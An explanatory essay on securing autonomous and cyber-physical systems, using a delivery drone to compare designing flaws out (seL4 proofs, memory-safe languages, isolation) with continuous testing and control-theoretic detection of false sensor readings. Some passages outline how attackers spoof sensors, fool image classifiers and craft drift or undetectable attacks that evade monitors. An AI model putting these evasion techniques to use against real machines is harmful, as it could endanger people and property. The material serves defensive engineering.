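# Designing out vulnerabilities or testing for them continuously in autonomous and cyber-physical systems

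## The two positions and the terms of the dispute

In a cyber-physical system, computers read sensors and control physical machinery through actuators, the motors, valves and brakes that turn the computers' output into movement. Cars, drones, factory robots, pacemakers, power grids and chemical plants are all examples. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006, as Cardenas recounts in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2021), and the foundation hoped to find engineering principles that apply across all these industries.

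A security flaw in an autonomous or cyber-physical system can injure people or wreck equipment, and engineers disagree about how to deal with it. Some think careful construction can prevent the flaws, or at least the harm. Others expect attackers to keep finding ways in for as long as the system is in service, so they rely on continuous testing, monitoring and repair. Some of the disagreement is about words, because the two sides often have different flaws and different kinds of prevention in mind.

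### A delivery drone

Suppose a company delivers parcels across a town by drone. A flight computer reads the gyroscope and other motion sensors and sets the speed of each motor. A separate mission computer holds the route, talks to the ground station over a radio link and handles the camera. A satellite receiver supplies the drone's position. A learned model, which is a program trained on example images instead of written as a set of rules, searches the camera picture for a clear place to land. The split between the two computers follows a research quadcopter that Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*; the example adds the parcels and the learned model.

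Unlike an office computer, a drone can fall and injure someone. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's manual for computers that run physical processes, says that human safety comes first for such equipment, whereas the confidentiality and integrity of data come first in an office. The manual treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

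That rule excludes a good deal of ordinary practice, which assumes that a computer can pause. An office computer can restart after an update without causing trouble. The flight software on a helicopter in Cofer's project originally ran its control cycle 50 times a second, and stopping that cycle for a restart would leave the aircraft without control. Cardenas mentions a power plant that shut down because a computer rebooted after a patch (a software change that repairs a known flaw). There may also be nobody present to step in. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, point out that an autonomous system has no human operator to correct odd behaviour, and that a remote security team can take days or weeks to fix an incident.

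Industrial equipment also stays in service longer than office equipment. NIST gives office equipment a life of three to five years and industrial equipment 10 to 15, sometimes longer; Cardenas puts most industrial control assets at 25 years or more. Their software needs updates throughout that time, and updating is slow. Both the vendor and the operator must test an update thoroughly, the operator has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may need revalidation afterwards. Cardenas adds that a patch might violate a machine's safety certification. After researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, the major manufacturers released updates, but he expected most embedded devices that monitor or control physical equipment to stay unpatched.

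Finally, some of the drone's inputs are physical rather than data. A gyroscope responds to vibration, and researchers have used loudspeakers to disturb a drone's gyroscope. The false reading enters before any software can check a password or signature, which is why *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes physical attacks as bypassing authentication and encryption outright.

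Both sides can use these facts. If a machine is hard to patch, its designers should remove flaws before it ships. But over 25 years of service, many of their assumptions will also stop being true. Cardenas notes that many older devices were designed for a trusted environment that no longer exists.

### "Patch and pray" against a continuing process

Cofer and colleagues took part in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. They describe the usual approach as a cycle in which someone finds a vulnerability, the developer patches that one, and then someone finds the next. They wanted to "break the cycle of 'patch and pray'" by keeping vulnerabilities out during development. Their methods included formal verification (a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or model meets its specification) and programming languages that rule out certain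 mistakes.

Repairs can introduce new vulnerabilities, which strengthens the case for designing them out. CyBOK's *Secure Software Lifecycle* (2021), a chapter of a British reference work on security, gives the example of Microsoft's early patches for Meltdown, a flaw in processor chips. The patches introduced a vulnerability into Windows 7 that was more serious than Meltdown.

The best-known statement of the other view comes from the cryptographer Schneier (2000), in *The Process of Security*: "Security is a process, not a product." He thought flaws were inevitable because computers keep getting more complex, and complexity makes them harder to secure, but that organisations could reduce their risk, watch for intrusions and repair the damage. Asked in an interview about the hope that technology would one day make people secure, Schneier (2002) answered in *Security Vision* that nobody has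 prevented murder in 4,000 years of civilisation, and that the best course online, as elsewhere, is to "do our best to manage the risks".

Schneier, writing about business networks, argues that security need not be perfect, because credit card companies lose billions to fraud each year and stay in business. That reasoning works where losses are small, frequent and financial, but it is much less reassuring for a drone above a school, where a failure could injure people.

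Schneier's main example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. Specialists had known about this mistake since the 1960s, yet it still accounted for over two-thirds of the 1998 advisories from CERT, a body that publishes security warnings. Schneier takes this as evidence that flaws will always be with us, but he explains the failure largely by economics, since software makers faced no liability and so had no reason to do better. Cofer and colleagues argue that a better language eliminates this kind of mistake. They seem to have the stronger argument on this example, but it doesn't answer Schneier's point about complexity, because no language eliminates mistakes in general. Hamad and Steinhorst give another reason to expect surprises, which is that designers assess risks with the information they have at design time and so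 don't account for attacks that appear later.

In practice each side borrows from the other. Cofer and colleagues gave their designs, source code and analysis results to a red team, a group engaged to attack a system and find its weaknesses before others do. The red team's trials of the quadcopter and of a full-sized helicopter are the best field evidence for their approach. Schneier's list of security processes begins with limiting each user's privileges and includes making products fail in a secure state, both of which are design decisions. He also thought ordinary product testing would never uncover security flaws. People who now argue for continuous testing mean something more hostile, namely red teams and fuzzing, in which one tool feeds a program very many generated inputs while another watches for failures. The two sides still disagree about whether the search for a given kind of flaw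 can ever stop.

A third group assumes that some attacks will succeed and asks how the machine can keep operating. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a vehicle architecture with backup modules and with different kinds of sensors and algorithms, so that one attack does not defeat them all. It also periodically reshuffles software and communication channels to make the system harder to predict. A detector compares the vehicle's behaviour with a stored model of normal behaviour and gives each observation an abnormality score. If the score passes a threshold, control switches from the primary module to a verified fallback. On the drone, that might mean abandoning the camera and flying home on a simpler routine. The scheme depends on the detector, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model of normal behaviour is hard to build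 and that errors in it produce false alarms and missed attacks.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Whether the drone has a vulnerability depends on what it is supposed to do and who is attacking it. According to Piessens (2019), in *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge*, a rigorous security question needs a description of the system, an objective that should survive attack, and an attacker model, which is a precise description of what the attacker can access, know and do. A vulnerability is then a property of the system that lets an attacker break a stated security or safety requirement.

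Cofer and colleagues were unusually explicit about their requirements and assumptions. The requirements included that the aircraft execute only well-formed commands from the ground station and that it fall back on a set behaviour if the radio link fails. They assumed that an authorised user of a military aircraft may order anything, including a crash, and that an attacker can always jam the link, since nobody can keep others off the radio spectrum. The designers could promise that the aircraft would reject unauthorised commands, but because of jamming they could not promise that it would receive authorised ones.

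Suppose the delivery drone runs the same software, and an attacker steals an operator's credentials and orders it to dive into a crowd. The drone obeys, and its software still meets the military requirements. The order is a harmful valid command, meaning that it is correctly formed and authenticated but causes harm. If the delivery company also requires that the drone never descend over people, the same code has a vulnerability.

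Piessens (2021) observes in *Software Security* that few systems have precise, explicit security objectives, so practitioners concentrate on known classes of bug that would break almost any objective. This focus is sensible, but it probably biases the discussion towards coding mistakes, and a drone can fail in other ways.

### Four sources of vulnerability

Coding errors are a familiar source of vulnerabilities. Suppose the camera software reserves a fixed amount of memory for the label at the start of each image and copies the label in without checking its length. A label that is too long will overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker who controls the excess may be able to make the program run their own instructions. In C and C++, the usual languages for embedded systems, the programmer has to prevent this.

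A system can have a design flaw even when every line of its code does what its author intended. If a drone's radio link carries no authentication, anyone with a suitable transmitter can command it. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team easily compromised the stock hobby quadcopter in several ways before the rebuilding began, including by hijacking its unencrypted communications.

Physical weaknesses of sensors come from the way they convert what they measure into a voltage. Feeding a sensor a false physical or radio signal is called spoofing, and the loudspeaker attack on the gyroscope is one example. Cardenas mentions attacks on satellite positioning that mislead a car's navigation system and bring the driver to a destination the attacker chose. A delivery drone that steers by satellite could be misled in much the same way.

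Learned models make another kind of error. Higgins and colleagues describe images with small alterations that look normal to a person but cause an image classifier to give the wrong answer. Someone might lay a printed sheet in a playground so that the drone's model mistakes the spot for clear ground. The drone could then land among children even though its camera works, its program runs correctly and its link is secure.

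The boundaries are not always clear. Piessens says no objective test can show which vulnerability caused a failure, since several different repairs might have prevented it. Satellite spoofing could count as a sensor weakness or as missing authentication in the satellite signal. The choice matters for repair because a drone maker can change the receiver but not the satellites.

### Three meanings of designing out

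Designing out a vulnerability means building the system so that the vulnerability cannot occur, or cannot lead to the harm in question. People use the phrase for three rather different achievements.

One approach is to remove a whole class of flaw. The standard example is memory safety, the guarantee that a program reads and writes only the memory it is entitled to use. Cofer and colleagues wrote the quadcopter's flight control functions in Ivory, a language with fixed-length arrays and no arithmetic on memory addresses, so the overlong image label cannot overwrite memory outside its array. Here, design and testing differ partly in when the check happens. Piessens notes that the same check on array bounds can be a rule of the language, a signal that a tester watches for, or a guard inside the running program.

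Another is to contain a flaw's effects. The research quadcopter's designers left its camera software untrusted and confined it to a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. The virtual machine ran on seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof that it enforces this kind of separation. Under this approach, called isolation, a compromised component can affect others only through permitted channels. The camera software may well still contain the flaw, and an attacker who finds it can take control of the camera.

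The last meaning of designing out a vulnerability is making the harm physically impossible. Chemical plants have relief valves that open under pressure and dikes that hold a spill, whatever the computers are doing. A safety instrumented system falls between these and ordinary software. It is a set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts a process down when a reading crosses a limit. NIST explains that engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the control system, but that some modern versions communicate with the control system or share a device with it. Even a separate one contains logic that an attacker might alter, so it belongs with containment more than with the relief valve. Cardenas points out that protections against accidents mostly assume independent, non-malicious failures, and that an attacker who knows this can violate the assumption.

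Applied to the drone, the sources and the meanings give twelve separate questions.

| Source, with a drone example | Remove the class of flaw | Contain the effects | Make the harm physically impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error: an overlong label takes over the camera software | Yes for memory errors, through the language; other bugs need other methods | Yes, if isolation keeps the camera software away from flight commands | A light airframe limits injury; the camera can still spy |
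| Design flaw: the link accepts anyone's orders | Yes, by authenticating orders, until someone steals a key | Poorly, since false orders use the permitted channel | A small battery limits how far a thief can fly it; the parcel is still lost |
| Sensor weakness: sound disturbs the gyroscope | One physical effect at a time | Partly, by comparison with other sensors | A light, slow drone does less damage when it falls |
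| Learned model: a printed sheet passes for clear ground | Only for narrowly specified changes to the image | Partly, by an independent check before landing | Guards keep the propellers away from people |

Engineers can move a circuit board's resonant frequency out of a sensor's range by drilling its holes differently, one of the remedies Cardenas lists. This protects against sound but not radio interference. Comparing sensors catches crude false readings, but Higgins and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how the measurements relate to one another can often construct false ones that agree. Doing so usually requires compromising several sensors at once. For learned models, Tsai and colleagues judge that defences with mathematical guarantees often require a great deal of computation and cover only specific attacks.

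How well a physical limit works depends on the type of harm and hardly at all on its source. Propeller guards work the same way whether a drone hits someone because of a coding error, a false signal or a stolen password, so they also protect against valid but harmful commands, which Cofer and colleagues exclude by assumption. But physical limits do not prevent theft or spying, and they also restrict legitimate use. For example, a drone light enough to be harmless when it falls can carry only very small parcels.

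## What can be proved about software, and what the proofs assume

Isolation keeps the delivery drone's camera software away from its flight commands only if the barrier between them has no flaws. Testers could attack the barrier for years without establishing that it has none, but a formal proof can establish this for a mathematical model of the barrier. The proof's practical value depends on how closely the real machine matches the model.

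### How a proof about a program works

Suppose the drone's radio program must forward a command to the flight computer only if the command carries a valid signature. Engineers first write that rule in formal logic, as a specification that for every message m, if the program forwards m, then m has a valid signature. They also need the program's code and a precise definition of what each instruction in its language does. They then prove that the rule holds on every path through the code. On the path that forwards the message, the signature check has returned "valid", and a separate proof establishes that the check returns this only for valid signatures. On the other path the program forwards nothing, so it cannot break the rule. Because m stands for any message, the proof covers every message, including those a tester might not try.

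The program repeats these steps for as long as the drone flies, so nobody can follow its paths to the end. The usual solution is to find an invariant, a statement that is true when the program starts and stays true after each repetition, so it holds however long the program runs.

For a larger system, the specification describes everything the program may do, and the theorem is that the program does nothing else. This relation between program and specification is called refinement. If the specification allows no behaviour that corrupts memory, for example, then the program never corrupts memory. Engineers can often prove such facts about the specification, which is shorter and simpler than the code.

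People write these proofs with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from seL4, the small operating-system core in the research quadcopter. It is a proof that swapping two access tokens leaves memory free of dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist), provided that memory contained none before the swap and each token is valid in its new place. The human-written proof has three short steps but relies on a large library of earlier results. Writing proofs is slow, expert work, although a system that He and colleagues built around a language model proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in a benchmark.

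Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a certain way, if some programs behave that way and others don't. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program ever forwards an unsigned command could also tell whether any calculation finishes. It would only need to check a program that runs the calculation and forwards an unsigned command only after the calculation finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can determine in general whether a calculation finishes.

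The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. A team verifying one program can find the invariants by hand and change the program when it cannot complete the proof. The designers of seL4 structured the kernel to make proof easier, for instance by keeping interrupts off during most of the kernel's work.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so any bug in it can do arbitrary damage. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of C that keeps only basic functions for itself and leaves others, such as device drivers, to run as ordinary programs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof that links an abstract specification of what each kernel call does to a more detailed design, the C code, and the machine code that the processor runs.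 Each level refines the one above, meaning that it behaves only in ways the higher level allows. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel therefore never crashes, enters an infinite loop or suffers a buffer overflow, whatever a hostile program passes to it.

The kernel took 2.2 person-years to build, and the proof that its C code meets the specification took about 20 more. Nine of those went into general tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would need about six person-years. Most of the labour went into establishing more than 150 invariants.

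The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, mainly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and incomplete updates. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already uncovered 16 before verification started in earnest. This is hardly a fair comparison of proof and testing, since the students were using the kernel, not attacking it. But many of the defects found during verification, though simple, could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

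Whenever developers change a verified kernel, they must repair the proofs that the change breaks. Small, local optimisations take little effort to reverify. But one change to the way programs reply to messages altered less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to reverify, or 17% of the original proof effort. So even the best-known example of designing flaws out requires continuing work, though this work results from the developers' own changes rather than from attackers' discoveries.

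### Three security theorems

In seL4, a program can act on memory or on another program only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to an object with a set of rights over it. One capability might let a program read a page of memory, and another might let it send messages on a particular channel. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so programs cannot forge them.

A running system can contain tens of thousands of objects and capabilities. The security theorems therefore use an access-control policy p, a simpler description that groups the objects into components and lists the authority each component has over the others. Let s be the system's state before a kernel call and s′ its state afterward.

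Authority confinement means that no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it. If the authority in the system is within the policy before a call, it is still within the policy afterwards, so a system that starts within the policy stays within it for as long as it runs. The theorem assumes that the policy does not let components hand capabilities to one another, and that the component making the call does not control any other.

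Integrity means that when a component makes a call, the system's state changes only in ways that the policy authorises for that component. A component that is authorised only to send messages to its neighbour can alter the neighbour's message buffer and wake it from waiting, but cannot change the rest of the neighbour's memory.

Confidentiality means that information reaches a component only where the policy permits. The theorem compares two runs of the system, because one run cannot establish this. The runs start in states s and t, which look identical to component B but may differ elsewhere. If the policy lets information flow to B from the component currently running, s and t must also match for that component. The theorem requires that after one step of execution, the resulting states s′ and t′ still look identical to B. If this holds for every such pair, nothing B can observe depends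 on information the policy withholds.

Code that refines a specification does not automatically preserve the specification's confidentiality. Suppose a specification allows a program to set some visible number to either 0 or 1. A program that chooses according to another component's secret still meets the specification. Klein and colleagues had to remove such free choices from the specification, and they also rewrote the kernel's scheduler, which decides what runs next. The confidentiality work took about 41 person-months in all, compared with about seven for authority confinement and integrity together. The theorem also restricts how people can use the kernel. For example, device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead of relying on interrupts, which could carry information between components.

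The most important exclusion is timing. Programs on the same processor often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When one program pushes another's data out of the cache, the second program's next read of that data takes longer, and an attacker who measures such delays may be able to infer what the first program was doing. None of the formal models behind the theorem includes time, so the theorem covers leaks through data the kernel stores but not leaks through delays. Integrity does not have this gap, and seL4's public list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, ties the assumption about side channels only to confidentiality.

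### The mission computer

In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), the team behind the kernel applies these theorems to the quadcopter's mission computer, assuming that an attacker may control the camera, its drivers, the image-processing software and all outside communication.

The design puts the camera software and the WiFi link in a virtual machine that runs Linux, because both depend on large amounts of unverified code. A separate cryptographic component holds the keys and encrypts, decrypts and authenticates messages. It has channels to the ground-station radio, the virtual machine, and the driver for the internal network that leads to the flight computer. No other component has a channel to that driver. The mission computer must meet four requirements.

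| Requirement | Why the design meets it |
|---|---|
| Only correctly authenticated commands from the ground station go to the flight computer | Commands have to pass through the cryptographic component, which forwards only those it has authenticated |
| Cryptographic keys do not leak | No other component has access to the memory that holds them; the virtual machine can only exchange messages with the cryptographic component |
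| The flight computer receives no additional messages | Only the cryptographic component can pass messages to the network driver |
| Untrusted camera software cannot influence the flight | Its one channel leads to the cryptographic component, which uses it to send image data to the ground |

Each reason in the table is either an isolation property of the kind seL4 enforces or a claim about the cryptographic component. Nobody has to examine the camera software or Linux, however many flaws they contain, because both are outside the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold.

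The team's argument slightly understates what must be trusted. A faulty network driver could send its own messages to the flight computer, so the driver needs some trust too. But an attacker in the camera software can reach the driver only through the cryptographic component, which makes the driver a poor target.

The result shows that the four requirements hold if the hardware behaves as modelled, the running system has exactly the connections in the design, the cryptographic component works and nobody can guess its key, and attackers stay within the stated limits. The reasoning from these conditions is sound, so a sceptic should examine the conditions.

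### Do the conditions hold?

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, stress that a proof is about a model and cannot by itself establish how a physical machine behaves. Proofs about software normally assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Rowhammer attacks violate this assumption by accessing some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Such an attack makes the machine insecure without refuting the theorem. Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018, exploits processors that guess which instructions come next, run them early and leave traces in the cache. Before then, an engineer could have used a reasonable-looking model to prove that those traces would never appear.

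Many devices write to memory without going through the processor, and the seL4 proofs assume that such devices are either absent or behave correctly. Cameras and WiFi adapters often work this way, and on the quadcopter they are controlled by software that the team presumes hostile. A separate hardware unit can limit which memory a device reaches, but the isolation argument then depends on that unit and on the people who set it up. The proofs also assume that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.

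The condition about connections is hard to meet because there are so many capabilities, and any of them could be set wrongly. The team generates the capabilities with a tool that also produces a proof that they connect the same components as the design. Some steps in the overall proof were still missing in 2018. The proof about the program that installs the capabilities covered a model of that program, not its code, and the step from the design to the four requirements was still argued informally. Cofer and colleagues report that most of the tool that assembled the software for both aircraft was also unverified.

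Which proofs apply also depends on the version of the kernel a machine runs. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that not all seL4 configurations are verified. In 2018 the full set of proofs applied to the standard version for one family of ARM processors, while the version with hardware support for virtual machines had only the proof that its code met the specification. The quadcopter ran Linux in a virtual machine, so the security theorems do not seem to have covered the kernel it flew with. Its isolation may still have been sound, but the evidence for it was weaker than "formally verified" suggests.

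One should expect problems in these gaps. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its verified code since 2009, but small ones in every class of unverified code around it.

The cryptographic component has to be correct, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the kernel. On the helicopter, the engineers wrote it in the memory-safe language Ivory, which the team acknowledges does not on its own give high assurance that code does what it should. The camera software also runs on the same computer as the cryptographic component, so a hostile program there might be able to infer the key from delays. Anyone with the key could then sign commands, so both the authentication and secrecy requirements would fail.

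### What a memory-safe language guarantees

A memory-safe language guarantees less than a full proof but takes much less work. Besides the limits on arrays and memory addresses, Ivory has no null pointers (references that point to nothing) and does not let a program reinterpret one type of data as another unless the conversion is safe. Cofer and colleagues place it in the same tradition as Rust, a more widely used language for low-level software. Ivory's type system enforces these rules on every program, so the programmer gets the guarantee without writing a specification or a proof. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the checker can reject some programs that would have run safely.

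Memory safety limits how a program uses memory but doesn't guarantee that the program does its job. Suppose a programmer reverses the signature check in the drone's radio program, so that it forwards unsigned commands and discards signed ones. The program would still be memory-safe, but an attempt to prove that it meets its specification would fail.

Klein and colleagues make a similar comparison with kernels written in type-safe languages. Such a kernel may still try to follow a null pointer, though it will report a controlled error where a C program might crash at random. That is a real improvement for an office computer, but a drone in mid-air may fall either way unless its designers have planned for the error. The proof of seL4 rules the error out. Klein and colleagues also point out that type-safe languages need supporting code that must itself be trusted and is often larger than the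 whole of seL4. Ivory keeps this code small, but it generates C, so the C compiler remains in the trusted computing base.

Still, a guarantee that takes less work than full proof is often the sensible choice. The helicopter's original mission software had 87,000 lines, nearly nine times as many as seL4, and verifying all of it in the same way would have taken decades of labour. Isolation lets engineers fully verify the kernel, write the components that handle commands in a safe language, and do neither for the camera software.

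### When the specification omits what matters

Klein and colleagues anticipate a cynic who objects that their proof only shows the code to have "no more bugs than the specification contains", and they accept that this is partly true. They respond by proving further properties of the specification that are closer to what users want, such as the three security theorems. This helps with any requirement that somebody has stated, but it cannot add a missing one. For example, the thief who uses stolen credentials to order the delivery drone into a crowd breaks none of the mission computer's four requirements.

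A better argument for proof is that it forces people to write down their assumptions, which shows testers where to look. The team behind seL4 says verification helps focus review and testing on critical unverified code. In one trial of the rebuilt helicopter, the red team started with full control of the camera's virtual machine, so it could directly attack the isolation on which everything else depended. Murray and van Oorschot add that other methods also rest on assumptions, which people discuss less often. Anyone who trusts a program because it survived fuzzing assumes that in service it will never reach a state the fuzzer missed.

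I find this reply convincing for assumptions that appear on a list, such as the one about devices that write to memory.

It is weaker for assumptions buried in a model. Nobody needed to write down that memory cells change only when a program writes to them until Rowhammer attacks showed otherwise. Even the explicit parts take work to understand. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, spent about a week on seL4's main theorem to prepare two lectures. They also counted more than 8,300 web pages that mention seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "zero bugs", claims the project itself does not make.

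The proofs also leave out sensors. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without a formal proof, which Cofer and colleagues accepted because the mission computer shields it from the outside world. The mission computer stops network messages, but it cannot stop sound from a loudspeaker aimed at a gyroscope. That sound can cause a false reading, and the aircraft can respond to it even when every program on board meets its specification. To rule out that kind of harm, a specification would have to describe how the aircraft moves as well as what its software does.

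## What control theory proves about false sensor readings and unsafe commands

Control theory, the mathematics of regulating physical systems, starts from a model of how a machine moves. Its theorems establish when a computer can detect or correct false sensor readings, and when it can keep the machine safe whatever command arrives. Like the seL4 proofs, these theorems are about a model, and some of their conditions are harder to meet than those of the seL4 proofs.

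### Recovering the true state

Control engineers often describe a machine with two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the machine's state at time step t, a list of numbers such as a drone's height and vertical speed. The commands to the motors are u(t), and the sensor readings are y(t). The matrices A and B describe how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The last term, e(t), is the error that an attacker adds. It has one entry for each sensor, which can be any number if the attacker controls that sensor and is zero otherwise.

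A system is observable if its readings over several steps, together with the known commands, determine its state. One accurate altimeter makes the drone's vertical motion observable, because two successive heights also give the speed. A vertical-speed sensor alone does not, because it measures changes in height but not the starting height.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many attacked sensors a cyber-physical system can tolerate. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, put the condition in a form that is easier to check: a computer can recover the system's state despite any s attacked sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

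Suppose three altimeters read 100, 100 and 140 metres, and an attacker controls at most one of them. The height must be 100 metres, because a height of 140 would mean that two altimeters were false. With only two altimeters, reading 100 and 140, one is false but there is no way to tell which. This agrees with the theorem, because removing any two altimeters leaves one in the first case, which is enough to determine the height, and none in the second.

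The factor of two comes from the need to rule out rival explanations. Suppose two different states could both account for the same readings, each with its own set of s false sensors. At most 2s sensors are false in one explanation or the other. The remaining sensors are accurate in both, so they must give the same readings in both states and cannot determine the state by themselves. If the system stays observable whichever 2s sensors are removed, no such pair of explanations exists. Otherwise, some attack on s sensors produces readings that fit two different states, and no amount of computation can decide between them.

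Detecting false sensor readings is easier than correcting them. If up to s sensors may be giving false readings, the system only has to stay observable after any s sensors are removed to detect that at least one is false.

| Independent altimeters | False readings always detectable | False readings always correctable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

No system can correct errors in half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems can correct errors in any number below half, but "almost all" means roughly that the property holds for matrices filled with random numbers, and engineers' matrices are not random. For example, if a drone has two altimeters and three vertical-speed sensors, removing both altimeters leaves its height unknown. It therefore cannot correct even one false altimeter, although almost all systems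 with five sensors can correct two false ones.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that, in their setting, if any controller can stabilise a system despite attacks on its sensors, then a computer can also recover the system's state. No controller can therefore stabilise the system if its state cannot be recovered under those attacks.

### What the count leaves out

The theorem's limit is on the number of sensors attacked, but a single attack may affect several at once. If all three altimeters calculate height from the same satellite signal, one false transmitter can make all three read 140 metres. Comparing the readings won't reveal the attack because they agree. Tsai and colleagues make the same point about cars, where extra sensors of the same type help against random faults but not against an attack designed for that type.

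A better set would be a barometer, a radar altimeter and a satellite receiver, because an attacker would need a different technique for each. Even these may share a cable, a power supply or a processor. In Fawzi and colleagues' model, a false reading can come from the sensor or from its communication link. So s should be the number of sensors that one attack can reach, which engineers have to judge from the hardware.

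The model also assumes linear dynamics, no random noise, and a defender who knows A, B and C exactly. The attacked set is unknown but does not change. Fawzi and colleagues justify keeping it fixed by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. This seems reasonable for hacked sensors, but less so for a transmitter that someone can point at one sensor and then another.

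Finding how many false sensors a system can tolerate can also take a lot of computation, because it may require a separate test for every subset of sensors, or about a billion tests for 30 sensors. Recovering the system's state is computationally hard in general too, since the best method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings. Fawzi and colleagues replaced this search with a problem that computers can solve efficiently, but the faster method needs a stricter condition to guarantee the right answer.

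The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as well established for a computer that can collect readings over several steps before it estimates the state. It describes estimation from the current reading alone as an active area of research, with no full analysis of noise and no general extension to nonlinear systems. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) had already extended the definition of observability after sensor removal to nonlinear systems, but the definition does not supply a fast estimator.

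Time spent collecting sensor readings matters for moving machines. A car at 20 m/s travels two metres in a tenth of a second, which leaves it less distance for braking.

Even an attack that only adds a constant offset to each sensor reading can be hard to detect. Ballotta and colleagues explain that the readings alone may not reveal the offset if A has an eigenvalue of 1, which means, roughly, that some feature of the state stays the same when nothing acts on it. The height of a hovering drone is an example. If every altimeter reads 40 metres too high, the readings match those of accurate altimeters on a drone 40 metres higher. A standard test model of a power grid has the same property. In such cases, the defender must still assume that only a few sensors are giving false readings.

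### Attacks that leave no trace

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) considers attackers who can interfere with the physical process as well as the sensors. It defines an attack as undetectable if the sensor readings during the attack match those that some normal operation would produce. No monitor can detect such an attack from the readings, however good its software is.

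For example, suppose an attacker controls a pump between two water tanks, and the only sensor measures the total volume of water in them. Pumping water from one tank to the other leaves the total unchanged, so the second tank can overflow without warning. A level gauge on each tank would reveal the movement.

In general, an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only the system's zero dynamics, the motions that can continue inside it while every sensor reading stays at zero. Whether these motions exist depends on the system's equations and on what the attacker can alter, so designers can look for them before building anything and then add a sensor or protect a valve. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed undetectable attacks on models of infrastructure, including one that destabilised a small power grid and another that stole water from a reservoir.

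In this analysis, a monitor that only checks whether the readings at each moment agree with one another cannot detect any attack on the process itself, because the readings still agree while the process goes wrong. A monitor that also compares the readings over time with the machine's equations is much harder to deceive. This supports using physical models in security monitoring, although their value depends on how accurately the equations describe the machine.

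These theorems assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the system's equations and state and unlimited computing power. If no undetectable attack exists even for this attacker, that is strong evidence of security, because weaker attackers cannot do better within the same model. A proof that such an attack exists is weaker evidence of danger, because a real attacker may not know the system well enough to carry it out.

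Pasqualetti and colleagues also distinguished detecting an attack from identifying which components the attacker controls. An attack on k components that no monitor can identify exists exactly when there is an undetectable attack on at most 2k components. With two altimeters, for example, an attacker who controls both can make them agree on a false height, so an attacker who controls only one can make them disagree without any monitor being able to identify which one is compromised.

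More recent work applies these conditions to encrypted sensor readings. An operator might encrypt readings to hide them from the computer that estimates the state, but this also makes false readings harder to notice. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) describes an encryption scheme in which a signal indicating an attack becomes visible without the secret key. The scheme assumes that the plant stays observable after the removal of any k sensors, so the plant still needs the extra sensors.

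### Slow drift, replayed readings and test signals

In a model without noise, any mismatch between the sensor readings and the model's equations reveals an attack. Real sensors are noisy, so a monitor has to ignore small mismatches, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping the mismatches small.

Suppose an altimeter's readings scatter by about a metre, and a monitor compares each one with a prediction based on the readings before it. An attacker makes the altimeter read too high, adding five centimetres of error every second. Each change is well within the scatter. The readings resemble a slow climb, which the autopilot cancels by descending. After ten minutes, the altimeter still reads 100 metres but the drone is at 70. An accelerometer would not help much, because a steady descent involves almost no acceleration. A second altimeter that works on a different principle would reveal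 the drift once the gap grew to a few metres.

Pasqualetti and colleagues remark that any attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it, and that noise can hide further attacks that resemble it statistically. Defenders therefore have to settle for limiting the error an attacker can introduce unnoticed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) does this by replacing exact detection with detection up to a stated tolerance. How much tolerance is acceptable depends on the machine and what it is doing, since an error of three metres hardly matters when a drone is cruising but can wreck it on landing.

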